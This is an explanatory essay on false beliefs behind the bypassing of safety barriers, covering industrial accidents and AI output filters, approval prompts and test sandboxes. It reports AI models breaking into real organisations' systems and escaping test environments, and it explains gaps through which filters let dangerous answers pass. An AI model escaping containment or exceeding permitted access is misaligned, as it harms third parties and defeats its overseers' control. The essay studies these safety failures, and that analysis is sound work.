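Around 20:00 the crew opened the rubber seal and began pumping seawater into the well to push out the remaining mud. This step was in BP's plan, so carrying it out did not in itself break a rule. But the crew was removing one barrier because it wrongly believed another one worked. By about 20:52 the fluid in the well was too light to hold back the oil and gas, which began to flow in.

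At that moment Vidrine was starting a phone call with Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer in Houston. According to BP's notes of a later interview, Hafle told Vidrine that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. Vidrine replied that he was fully satisfied with the test. Hafle said he had not been sure which test Vidrine meant and assumed Vidrine had concluded there was no problem.

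Like the outsiders in Woods's simulator study, Hafle noticed the contradiction quickly. He had not taken part in the long discussion on the rig, and he could see data from the well on his own computer. But he left the decision to the person on the rig, and the pumping continued. The call ended at 21:02. One expert estimated that the oil and gas did not pass the blowout preventer until about 21:38, so the crew still had time to close the well and repeat the test.

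At 21:20 Anderson told his supervisor by telephone that the test had gone well and everything was fine. About 20 minutes later mud began to spew onto the rig. The gas ignited at 21:49.

### What did the people on the rig believe?

Anderson, Revette and the third Transocean man in the discussion died in the explosion. Vidrine and Kaluza survived but declined to speak to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Their accounts come from notes that BP's investigators took. Lambert testified, but he was also a BP employee. Transocean disputed BP's claim that the Transocean crew had supplied the false explanation.

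A federal judge who later heard the civil case thought the theory had more likely come from Kaluza, who had sent colleagues a detailed defence of it five days after the explosion without crediting Anderson. Lambert also testified that he had asked Kaluza on the night of the explosion whether such an effect was possible, and Kaluza had said it was. But the commission's investigators had found the three BP accounts consistent with each other and had seen no evidence against them. Both inquiries concluded that the BP leaders and the drill crew had accepted the test, regardless of who suggested the theory.

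Kaluza's message suggests that he really believed in the bladder effect, since he was still defending it after the explosion had made it look absurd. But he also had a strong reason to show that his decision had been sensible.

Vidrine's belief is harder to establish. He told BP's investigators that the pressure had worried him, and that he had talked about it so long that the drill crew found it funny. If this is true, at least one person had serious doubts, and either the kill line reassured him or the others wore him down. The judge gave little weight to his story about the crew joking, because other testimony and the well data showed that the crew had taken the test seriously.

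Roberts and colleagues had to work from the same incomplete record. They sorted passages from investigation reports and testimony into categories such as expectation, experience and understanding. For the first part of the test, two people separately sorted passages from two of the main reports. They agreed well, scoring 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they read the reports in much the same way, but not that the reports were right about the crew. Roberts and colleagues caution that the documents may reflect the lawyers' mental models as much as those of the people on the rig.

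## Is a false belief really the reason, and how often?

People often disable the safeguards on industrial machines, and safety experts say they do it mainly to save time and effort. No survey or accident study has measured how often a false belief was the reason. But a false belief can contribute even when the person wants to save time, because someone who bypasses a guard usually has some idea of how dangerous that is, and the idea can be wrong.

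### How often do people disable safeguards?

The best-known figure comes from Germany, where public accident insurers also inspect workplaces. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected 940 short questionnaires in 2004, mostly from people attending the insurers' training courses. About 65% came from the insurers' inspectors or companies' own safety specialists.

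On average, the respondents estimated that 14% of the safeguards on machines were permanently defeated (the industry's usual term for bypassed) and another 23% temporarily. The often quoted 37% is the sum of these average estimates. Nobody counted any safeguards, and the estimates varied widely. The companies' safety specialists put the total at about 32% and the inspectors at 38%.

Others have since quoted the estimate with too much confidence. A press release on the website of DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, reported it as at least 37% of machines, although the estimate was for safeguards. AIChE's *Safety Minute* (2020), a safety leaflet for chemical engineers, states as fact that employees intentionally disable one-third of all safety devices on machinery.

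A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, gathered answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. The first survey covered metalworking and this one covered many industries, so the lower figure doesn't by itself show an improvement. In wood and metal companies, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. However, 57% of the respondents thought the practice had become less common over the previous decade.

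The two surveys also counted different things. If someone has defeated one of a machine's three guards, a third of its safeguards are defeated, but a survey of machines counts the whole machine as affected. People also chose whether to answer the second survey, which DGUV advertised at trade fairs and on social media, so those who worried about the problem may have been more likely to take part.

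Both surveys support the claim that bypassing is common in German factories. The later one also puts the estimate for the chemical industry at 22.4% of machines. Neither gives a separate figure for nuclear plants or railways, where the barriers and the consequences of disabling them can be very different.

### What reasons did the experts give?

Apfeld and colleagues also asked why people defeat safeguards. Respondents answered in their own words and could give several reasons, and the researchers sorted the 1,605 reasons into categories:

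| Reason given | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time, working faster | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure of time or performance | 226 | 14% |
| Poor ergonomics of the machine or safeguard | 177 | 11% |
| Making certain operating modes easier | 153 | 10% |
| Making the work simpler or easier | 122 | 8% |
| Raising production | 118 | 7% |
| Not knowing the hazard, or not thinking about it | 99 | 6% |
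| Disregarding or underestimating the risk | 80 | 5% |
| Organisational obstacles and other reasons | 39 | 2% |

The two categories closest to a false belief account for 179 mentions, or 11% of the total. Even these mix mistakes with indifference, since a person who disregards a risk may fully understand it. At most 19% of the 940 respondents raised the subject, and that assumes each mention came from a different person.

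The 11% is a share of the explanations that experts gave for other people's behaviour, so it does not measure the share of bypasses caused by misunderstanding. The categories also overlap. For example, an operator might remove a guard to work faster because he wrongly thinks it protects only against flying dust. An expert would probably record the visible benefit, "saves time", and the false belief would not appear in the table.

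### What did the operators think?

A second, longer questionnaire by Apfeld and colleagues covered 202 machines with defeated safeguards. Inspectors filled it in when they found such a machine on a routine visit or when staff told them about one. Most of the machines were not old, and 58% of those with a known date had been built in 1995 or later.

On the form, inspectors, safety specialists and operators rated the danger created by the bypass from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Inspectors and safety specialists rated it 4.23 on average, and operators rated it 2.53. Of 178 operators, 121 rated the danger lower than the inspector did and 11 rated it higher. Over 80% did not feel unsafe at the machine, and about a third thought it needed no safeguard.

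This is the best survey evidence that false beliefs about hazards are common among people who work with disabled barriers. The researchers' explanation is that after a thousand uneventful shifts, people come to think nothing will ever happen. They also argue that operators rarely weigh the risk of something they do every day, so most are not knowingly gambling.

But the comparison has several problems. It treats the inspectors' rating as the correct one, although inspectors see accidents more often than operators do and may overrate the danger. The form defined a low rating as a slight injury and a high one as death or permanent disability, so an operator who thought a fatal accident was possible but extremely unlikely had no clear way to answer. Inspectors completed only about 31% of the forms on site and were allowed to answer for operators they could not question, so some of the "operators'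 beliefs" are inspectors' guesses.

Some answers suggest that operators knowingly broke the rules. About 29% of the operators reportedly accepted the higher risk of an accident and considered themselves brave. Almost 90% knew that the safeguard was defeated. Only about 5% did not, and theirs was the clearest false belief, because they thought the safeguard was still in place.

None of this shows whether the operators understood what the safeguard was for, because the form didn't include that question. The later DGUV survey had no question about misunderstanding either, although its text describes underestimated risks and ignorance of hazards as a major factor in unsafe behaviour.

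### Could they have done the work with the safeguard on?

Sometimes an operator has no practical alternative to defeating a safeguard. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) report in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, an English account of the same German project, that some maintenance could not be done any other way. For about 30% to 40% of the machines where people had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or set-up, the inspectors' forms listed no safe way to do that work.

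For example, a milling machine may stop whenever its door opens, but the person setting it up needs to see exactly where the tool meets the metal. If the window is dirty and the machine has no slow, supervised mode for working with the door open, the operator has to choose between keeping the safeguard and doing the job. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise attributes much of the problem to machines that lack safe solutions for set-up and troubleshooting. In the later DGUV survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards.

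The engineer Franco Tomei writes that he has at least twice reviewed machines whose protective devices made them unusable. *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012) lists eleven incentives for a designer to check, such as greater speed, better visibility and less walking, and none of them is a misunderstanding. Tomei reasons that a rational worker would not defeat a device without something to gain. That is plausible, but a worker who correctly sees a gain can still misjudge the danger.

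Bad design also cannot explain why operators leave a safeguard off after the difficult task is over. In 69% of the German cases, they did not restore it for automatic running. Some may have found restoring it too much trouble, but most could have reversed the bypass quickly. The researchers think operators may have left it off because they thought the danger was low.

According to about 60% of the forms, the company tolerated defeating safeguards, and according to 14%, it expected operators to do so. In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to do it. An operator who learns a bypass from the manufacturer may reasonably conclude that it is harmless, so tolerance can create false beliefs as well as being an alternative explanation for the bypassing.

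DGUV's respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines in companies where a superior had known about it, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. They also reported resulting accidents about twice as often in companies where a superior had known (36.8% against 17.9%). Tolerance may well encourage bypassing, but the same people supplied both answers, and someone who notices many defeated machines is also more likely to notice that a superior knows.

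### Bypassing as a trade of risk for convenience

In *Theory of Safety-Related Violations of System Barriers*, Polet, Vanderhaegen and Wieringa treat bypassing a barrier as a decision with three kinds of consequence. The cost is the immediate effort of getting past the barrier. The benefit is what the person gains afterwards, such as time. The deficit is the harm that may follow because the barrier is gone.

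Polet and colleagues define benefit, cost and deficit by comparing the bypass with the prescribed procedure. Let *f* measure how bad a situation is for the operator, counting both workload and danger, and let *D* be *f* with the bypass minus *f* with the prescribed procedure. A negative *D* is a benefit, a positive *D* below the threshold the operator can accept is a cost, and a *D* above that threshold is a deficit. The operator combines all three into an overall judgement. Polet and colleagues expect people to cross a barrier most readily when the benefit is high and both the cost and the perceived deficit are low.

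Their example is the cleaning of a roller on an industrial printing press. The procedure requires the operator to put on rubber gloves and press the emergency stop before wiping the part of the roller within reach. The operator then releases the stop, turns the roller a little and repeats the process. A quicker method is to leave off the gloves and hold a sponge against the roller while it turns. This saves 90 seconds, or 57% of the time, but exposes the operator to solvent and the risk of a crushed hand.

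The theory often describes knowing violations better than it describes mistakes. But Polet and colleagues also allow that a barrier crossing can result from a wrong assessment of the cost, benefit or possible deficit. In the theory, a false belief can therefore be a wrong estimate in an otherwise sensible calculation.

Suppose a printer can save 90 seconds by wiping a roller while it turns instead of stopping the press, and he would give up 1,000 hours of his time to avoid a crushed hand. Since 1,000 hours is 3.6 million seconds, the shortcut is worth it to him as long as the chance of the injury is below 1 in 40,000. He thinks it is 1 in 100,000, so he leaves the press running. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, he would have stopped the press had he known, and his false belief explains what he did. If the true chance is 1 in 50,000, his belief is still false, but knowing the true chance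 would not have changed his decision.

People rarely calculate like this, and Polet and colleagues used their own judgement to rate how likely each combination was to lead to a bypass. But the example does let us define a false belief as the reason if the person would have left the barrier alone after learning the truth, with the same deadline and the same inconvenient machine.

### Knowing how a barrier works but not what it is for

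Busby and Hughes (2003), in *Effects that defeat risk reducing measures*, examined reports of the 50 most recent oil and gas drilling accidents in an industry collection. They identified 116 barriers that existed or should have, and inferred what had undermined 112 of them.

Some operators had misjudged a hazard. In one case they left heavy cylinders unsecured during a lift, probably because they underestimated how sharply the load could move. In another they had learned to leave a side plate open because the assembly usually held together without it. Busby and Hughes were more interested in cases where operators understood how a barrier worked but misread the designer's intention. One operator saw that a tank had an automatic cut-off and walked away during filling. The device was supposed to stop the flow, but the designer had meant it only as a backup for an occasional lapse, and it was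 not reliable enough to end every filling.

Designers can miss this problem because they start with a danger and then choose a device, while operators see the device and have to guess its purpose. A test of technical knowledge may not reveal the problem either. The operator could have explained correctly what the cut-off did, but because he relied on it, nobody was watching the tank any more, and a barrier had been lost.

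Busby and Hughes's study supports the view that misunderstandings of a barrier's purpose occur in real accidents, but it does not report what share of the barrier failures they caused. In many of the cases nobody disabled anything, as when a valve clogged.

### Bayer CropScience: interlocks bypassed during a start-up

On 28 August 2008 a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), records two deaths and eight injuries.

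The vessel, called the residue treater, used warm solvent to break down leftover methomyl, a pesticide. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, and the heat speeds up the decomposition, so too much methomyl can start a reaction nobody can stop. The crew was supposed to fill the treater with clean solvent and heat it to a minimum temperature before adding any methomyl residue. An interlock enforced this order.

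*CSB report on Bayer CropScience* (2011), a repost of the agency's findings, identifies the intentional overriding of this interlock as a principal cause of the accident. The treater was designed for less than 1% methomyl, but EHS Today's *CSB Bayer Explosion Caused by Runaway Chemical Reaction*, which covers the preliminary findings, reports a concentration of up to 20%.

There is good evidence of production pressure. According to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*, investigators concluded that Bayer restarted the unit too early after a long maintenance shutdown, under pressure to resume production and before completing equipment checks and a safety review. Operators had averaged almost 20 hours of overtime a week for three months, and some shifts lasted 18 hours.

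Conditions before the start-up could also have led the operators to a false belief. The CSB found that they had not received adequate training, nobody had reviewed and approved the operating procedures, and the control board was not properly configured for a newly upgraded computer system. Operators in this position might not know what the interlock protected against, or might think a faulty new control system was blocking them for no reason.

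"Intentional" means only that the operators meant to override the interlock. They could have known that a runaway reaction might follow, or believed that the solvent and temperature requirements were a formality. These published findings do not show which, and a tired crew under pressure might have overridden the interlock in either case.

A much clearer false belief appeared during the emergency response. The unit also handled methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984. The unit's monitoring system for this gas was out of service when the start-up began, but Bayer's emergency staff presumed it was working. This belief did not help them meet a deadline or benefit them in any other way.

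### Mottarone: the clamped brake

The Mottarone cable car ran up a mountain from Stresa in northern Italy. On 23 May 2021, the cable pulling one of its cabins snapped as the cabin neared the top. An emergency brake should have gripped a second, fixed cable and held the cabin in place. But staff had left clamps on the brake that kept it open, so the cabin ran back down the line and fell. Fourteen people died and one child survived.

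The service manager admitted to prosecutors that he had left the clamps on. The brake had been engaging when nothing was wrong, which stopped the service, and repairs had not fixed the fault. His lawyer said the manager would never have let passengers travel if he had thought the cable might break. The manager also said two superiors knew about the clamps, which they denied. All three reached plea agreements in 2025, which in Italy end a case without a full trial of the evidence.

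This was a knowing violation, because the manager knew before the cabin left what the brake did and that it was off. If his account is true, he was wrong only about how likely the passengers were to need it.

That error is easy to understand, because haul cables very rarely break. His estimate for a single journey may not have been far off, but he was running many journeys without the brake, which was there for this rare event. He also had a strong reason to say afterwards that he had thought a break impossible. The spurious activations explain why he wanted the brake disabled, but they were not evidence about the strength of the cable.

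### Why accident reports can mislead

Investigators study the bypasses that ended badly, which may differ from the rest. Suppose that people bypass a barrier 1,000 times, 900 times knowing the danger and 100 times because they falsely believe there is none. Those who know the danger take some care, so only 1 in 300 of their bypasses leads to an accident, compared with 1 in 20 for those who take no care because they see no danger. Three accidents then follow from knowing violations and five from false beliefs. False beliefs therefore account for 10% of the bypasses but more than 60% of the accidents.

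The German experts could therefore be right that people mostly defeat safeguards for convenience, even if false beliefs were behind most of the serious accidents. But if people who knowingly break the rules take bigger risks, false beliefs could instead account for a smaller share of serious accidents than of bypasses. Nobody has collected the figures that would settle this, because that would require learning what people believed when they bypassed a safeguard and no accident followed.

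Hindsight is another difficulty. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study human error, have long warned that people who know how an accident ended see the danger signs as much clearer than they were at the time. A bypass then looks reckless, because it is hard to imagine anyone missing the hazard. The international advisory group that first assessed the Chernobyl operators judged them in this way, and later withdrew much of its judgment.

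Busby and Hughes acknowledge that their own data have weaknesses, because people reconstruct the past inaccurately, overestimate what anyone could have foreseen, and have incentives to present events in a certain way. They add that a designer who hears of an accident tends to blame the operator's foolishness rather than an unhelpful design. But investigators who are determined not to blame anyone can make the opposite mistake by accepting a convenient story about a misunderstanding.

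### How to tell a false belief from a knowing violation

Whether the crew hid the bypass doesn't prove whether they acted on a false belief. Hiding it suggests that they knew a rule forbade it, but they may still have thought the rule pointless. Openness doesn't prove an honest mistake either, since people have little reason to hide what their managers tolerate. In the German study, about a third of the operators told colleagues that they had bypassed the machine's safeguards, and nearly as many did not.

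It also helps to know whether other crews did the same. If crews at separate companies with the same manual all bypass the barrier, a shared false belief is likely, though an inconvenient machine and a tight schedule could lead to the same bypass without any misunderstanding. Comparing them with crews that have the same machine and schedule but better information is more informative. If the better-informed crews leave the barrier on, the false belief probably explains the bypass.

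People who act as though the disabled barrier still works give stronger evidence of a false belief, especially when their own safety depends on it. Emergency staff who trust a dead gas monitor are not knowingly accepting danger for convenience. Special precautions are evidence against a false belief, since a crew that posts a lookout after switching off an alarm evidently knows what the alarm was for.

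The best test is to correct the belief and see whether people act differently. After a warning, users of the type of switch involved at Buncefield began to fit the padlock. Their switches were no more convenient than before, so the new information probably changed their behaviour. Nobody can run this test on the Wootton Bassett crew after the event.

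## Can the same thing happen to AI output filters and approval prompts?

A developer who builds a product on an AI model can often weaken the model's output filter by changing one setting, and a programmer can tell a coding agent to stop asking for permission. Several filter settings from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are easy to misunderstand. But no published incident report appears to document a team that weakened a filter because it misread a setting, so the claim that this happens is an inference from other industries.

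### How an output filter works

An output filter uses a classifier, a separate model that scores each answer for different kinds of harm, such as hate speech or dangerous instructions. The filter withholds the answer if a score exceeds a set threshold. Many services also check the user's request, called the prompt, before the model answers.

Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models through Google Cloud, divides scores between 0 and 1 into four bands: negligible, low, medium and high. The developer chooses which bands to block. In one sample result, the filter blocked an answer because its score of 0.95 for the probability of being dangerous content fell in the high band.

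A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, and the right balance depends on the product. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the programming interface (API) for Gemini, gives the example of a video game whose dialogue may need more dangerous content than other products. Changing a filter's threshold is therefore a normal part of setting up a product, whereas the crews in most of the industrial cases departed from a procedure.

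Providers differ in how much control they give developers over filtering. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* says customers need approval to turn off the main filters or to make them label content without blocking it. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default on newer models, but always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children. OpenAI offers a moderation service that scores content but doesn't block it, so the developer's own program has to act on the scores.

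### A probable harm or a severe one?

A high score can mean the content is very likely to be harmful, or that the harm would be severe. The Gemini API's filter uses probability alone. Google warns developers about this with two example sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability, though a reader might consider the second more severe.

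Suppose a chatbot produces two answers. One is a mild insult, which the classifier scores at 0.95 because it is plainly abusive. The other gives dangerous advice about mixing household chemicals, but it resembles ordinary cleaning advice, so the classifier scores it at 0.30. The developer has chosen to block only answers with high probabilities, so the filter removes the insult and the dangerous advice reaches the user.

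Suppose the insult would do 1 unit of harm if correctly classified as harmful, and the chemical advice would do 1,000. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the expected harm is 0.95 units for the insult and 300 for the advice, so the filter has let through the answer with more than 300 times the expected harm.

A developer who understands the setting might accept this and rely on other protection against dangerous advice. But one who takes "high" to mean "severe" would expect the filter to let the insult through and block the advice. This developer would know the limit but misunderstand what it protected against, as the Chernobyl operators did with their reactivity margin.

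The setting's name in the API is "block_only_high". The Neural Base, a minor tutorial site, explains it as "block only severe cases" and describes the next setting in terms of severity too. There is no evidence that anyone weakened a filter because of the site, but its author made this mistake while trying to explain the settings to others.

Google Cloud adds a separate severity score. According to Google's guide, the Cloud API uses both scores by default and blocks an answer if either one reaches the chosen band. If the chemical advice had a high severity score, the filter would block it despite its probability score of 0.30. But the Cloud console, the website where developers can adjust the settings by hand, uses only probability and would let the same answer through.

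The documentation is also inconsistent. Google's *SafetySetting*, a reference page for programmers, lists probability alone as the API's default method. An earlier version of the Google guide limited that default to models older than Gemini 1.5, which may explain the difference. According to the current guide, blocking only the high band will also stop most content classified as dangerous, but the guide later describes this setting as the one that blocks the least.

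### Labels that point the wrong way

Microsoft's main filters rank content by severity. In its examples, Microsoft rates "I hate you! You are so stupid" as low and a call to wipe out an ethnic or religious group as high. A threshold of "Low" is the strictest setting because it blocks everything of low severity or above, while "High" blocks only high-severity content.

Yet in June 2026 the documentation for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, had the labels backwards. Microsoft described "Low" as the least restrictive setting and "High" as the most restrictive. A second Microsoft page repeated the mistake. The older *Configure content filters* correctly describes blocking low, medium and high severity content as the strictest configuration.

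The setup instructions could make the mistake worse. Microsoft advises developers to start with a restrictive filter by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and then to adjust them downward. A developer who did this would start with the weakest filter, and each attempt to relax it would make it stricter. Developers who lowered the threshold might notice that the filter was blocking more, but those who left it on "High" would see very few harmless answers blocked and might conclude that the filter was working well.

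A careful reader could find the error, because the descriptions next to the labels correctly state what each setting blocks. But a wrong label from a large software provider could give many unconnected teams the same false belief, as the switch maker's description of the padlock apparently did before the Buncefield explosion.

The same words can also mean different things at different companies. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Amazon's cloud division uses "low", "medium" and "high" for the classifier's confidence, whereas Microsoft uses them for severity. The services differ in other ways too:

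| Service | What the score or level measures | Setting that blocks most | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Probability | Low and above | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later |
| Google Cloud, API | Probability and severity | Low and above | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later |
| Google Cloud, console | Probability | Low and above | Off |
| Microsoft, main text filters | Severity | Low | Medium |
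| OpenAI, moderation service | Confidence | Set by the developer's program | Scores only, no blocking |

### Defaults that change with the model

A developer who never changes a setting can still end up with a false belief about it, because the provider may change the default. In July 2024, the Gemini API blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm by default. By November 2025, Google had changed the default to no blocking for its newer stable models, while most other models kept the old default. The current default is off for Gemini 2.5 and later.

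Suppose a team built a product in 2024 and relied on the default filter setting. Two years later, the team switches to a newer model by changing the model's name in its code. The adjustable filter is now off, although nobody chose this, and the team may believe that it still works. In Google Cloud, "off" also means that Google returns no scores, so the team would not see what the filter would have caught.

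Google justifies the new default by the model's "inherent safety", meaning that the model should avoid producing most harmful content. The product may therefore be no less safe than before. But a team that counts the filter as a second barrier would be wrong, because the filter is off by default.

Outdated instructions can help the old belief persist. A page on Mintlify, a documentation site, lists the default as medium and above beside an example that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's Cloud guide lists the default as off in one place and as medium and above in another.

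The effect of a threshold can also change while its number stays the same. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores and warns that developers may have to recalibrate rules based on them. In the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a user quotes older documentation that said the scores should not be treated as probabilities. Kivlichan writes in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the newer model's scores more accurately represent the probability of a policy violation. A limit of 0.7 that a team tuned on the old scores could therefore be stricter or looser on the new ones.

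### What the filter does not check

Developers can set Microsoft's filters separately for prompts and answers, and some filters cover only one. For example, one filter checks prompts for attempts to override a model's instructions, while another checks answers for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

This makes it easy to misread a test. A developer might type in a violent threat, get an error and conclude that the output filter works. But the error means the service rejected the prompt, so the model produced no answer for the output filter to check. Microsoft suggests a test of this kind and accepts either an error or a blocked answer as a sign that the filters are active, but only a blocked answer would show that the output filter works.

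Developers may also misunderstand the filters on agents, which are AI systems that can use tools such as a search engine or a database. In Foundry, an agent's filter completely replaces the filter on the underlying model, but a developer might expect both to apply. In Microsoft's example, the model has a filter for violence, and the agent has its own filter that covers the user's messages and the final answer but not tools. The system therefore doesn't check for violence in anything that passes between the agent and its tools.

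A product may also keep running after its filter stops working. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the user gets an unfiltered answer. The reply carries the normal success code, and only an error message in a separate field shows that the filter didn't run. OpenAI's service can likewise return an error in place of a score. A developer who doesn't check for these errors could mistake an unfiltered answer for one that passed.

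A developer could easily misread some zero scores from OpenAI's moderation model as clean results. The model does not check images for harassment or for sexual content involving minors, and it returns 0 in these categories for an image sent without text, whether or not the image contains such content.

A developer's question in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* shows how such misunderstandings can combine. The developer was checking images with the service, which had flagged one for violence with a score of 0.35. Treating confidence as if it were severity, the developer wondered whether to allow flagged images that scored below 50%, and whether a sexual score above 50% meant pornography or "a woman in a short skirt".

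The developer also considered zero tolerance for harassment and for sexual content involving minors, with more lenient rules for violence. In the example, the scores for both strict categories were exactly 0. If the developer was sending only images, only the lenient rules would have had any effect. But this was one person's question, and the thread does not show what the developer eventually did.

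### Why teams want looser filters

Teams also have ordinary reasons to loosen a filter. In December 2025 a customer complained on Microsoft's support forum that the default filter was blocking legitimate inputs. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's staff, suggested creating a custom filter with different severity levels. The advice was reasonable, but following it means changing the setting that Microsoft had labelled backwards.

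Filters also add a delay, which Microsoft estimates at 50 to 100 milliseconds per check. An agent that uses tools 20 times might need 42 checks: one on the prompt, one on the final answer, and one before and one after each tool use. If they run one after another, the user waits an extra 2.1 to 4.2 seconds. For products that handle many requests, Microsoft recommends starting with only the essential checks.

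Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built constitutional classifiers, filters trained on a written list of allowed and forbidden content, mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An early version withstood determined attacks but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that an improved version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

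Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed about one fortieth of the computing power of a simpler design the researchers had built for comparison. At a million requests a day, that is about 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 extra refusals at the 2025 rate.

These figures come from a developer measuring its own filters, which cover a narrow range of subjects. A small company that needs to filter insults or medical advice may have far more false alarms. But the figures suggest that better filters can remove much of the reason for loosening them. They also make it harder to tell whether a team loosened its filter because of a misunderstanding, since a team with thousands of wrongly refused customers might do so even if it understood every setting.

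### How often do people approve what a coding agent wants to do?

A coding agent writes and runs programs on a user's computer. Before doing something that could cause damage, such as deleting files, it may show the user the proposed action and wait for approval. Here the barrier is the user's judgement, and it works only if the user reads and understands the request.

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of approval prompts. The high rate suggests inattention, but could also mean that most of the proposed actions were fine.

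Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. One group of users approves 93% of requests without reading them, letting through about 93 harmful ones. Another group reads every request, rejects all 100 harmful ones, and rejects another 6,900 because the code is clumsy or unnecessary. Both groups approve 93,000 requests, so researchers would need to know how often each group approves harmful requests to tell them apart.

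Users can also let the agent act without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent, although an interruption can come too late to stop a file from being deleted. The users may also have come to trust the agent because nothing had gone wrong, which is weak evidence about rare accidents. The study recorded what people did, so it can't show which explanation is right.

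One Claude Code option that turns off approval prompts has "dangerously" in its name, so few people could choose it without realising they were giving up some protection. A more limited permission may be easier to misunderstand. For example, a user who tells an agent not to ask again about a command may be thinking of one file, while the permission covers every later use of that command in the project.

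In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, a classifier decides whether an action can go ahead without the user's approval. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review where mistakes would be serious, but users who rarely see it make a mistake might come to believe that they can skip that review.

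An organisation can also be wrong about what its own staff do. A manager may allow an agent to work on important systems because they believe a programmer approves every action, when the programmer has switched off the approval requests. The supervisor in the storage tank example made the same mistake about the hourly checks.

### How strong is the comparison with industrial accidents?

The documentation shows that a developer could easily form a false belief about a filter, and in the tutorial and the forum question, people misread scores or settings. There is no comparable evidence that a team has acted on such a belief and that harm followed. For approval requests, the published figures measure users' behaviour but not their beliefs.

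The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that they don't occur. Investigators at Buncefield could examine the switch and its documents, but when a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the public rarely learns what the filter's threshold was, let alone why someone chose it. The team that set the threshold may never find out that it misread the setting, because a weak filter produces fewer complaints about blocked answers than a strict one.

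A misread filter may also do less harm than a disabled safety switch, because the model may refuse the request itself and most of what these filters block is far less dangerous than an explosion. A developer can also test a filter with hundreds of examples in an afternoon, whereas nobody can safely overfill a petrol tank to see what happens. But the test helps only if the developer chooses examples that would expose the mistake. Someone who believes that "high" means "severe" might test the filter with obvious threats, which score high on both scales, and get the results they expected.

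## Can it happen to AI stop controls and isolated test environments?

In 2026 Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It considered this safe because the test environment was meant to have no internet connection. The environment did have one, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI's models also escaped from a test environment that summer, but that environment really was isolated, and some staff had seen signs that the isolation was failing. US authorities have investigated two older, simpler cases, involving a self-driving test car and a share-trading program.

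### Tempe: the test car's emergency brakes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to develop a self-driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, with a human operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes which protections were off and why.

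Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Uber had designed the car this way with Volvo's help. According to both companies, the radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brakes also could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

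Uber's own system could brake in an emergency, but only up to about three quarters of the car's maximum braking on that road. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system withheld braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber intended this delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If the car still could not avoid the collision within the limit, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

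The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for a second. The operator's account was streaming a television show, and she had spent most of the last six seconds looking down. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

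Volvo later simulated the crash with its own safety systems switched on, varying how the woman walked. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real car might have done worse. But a British test with a dummy on a closed course found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

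The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. It judged that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

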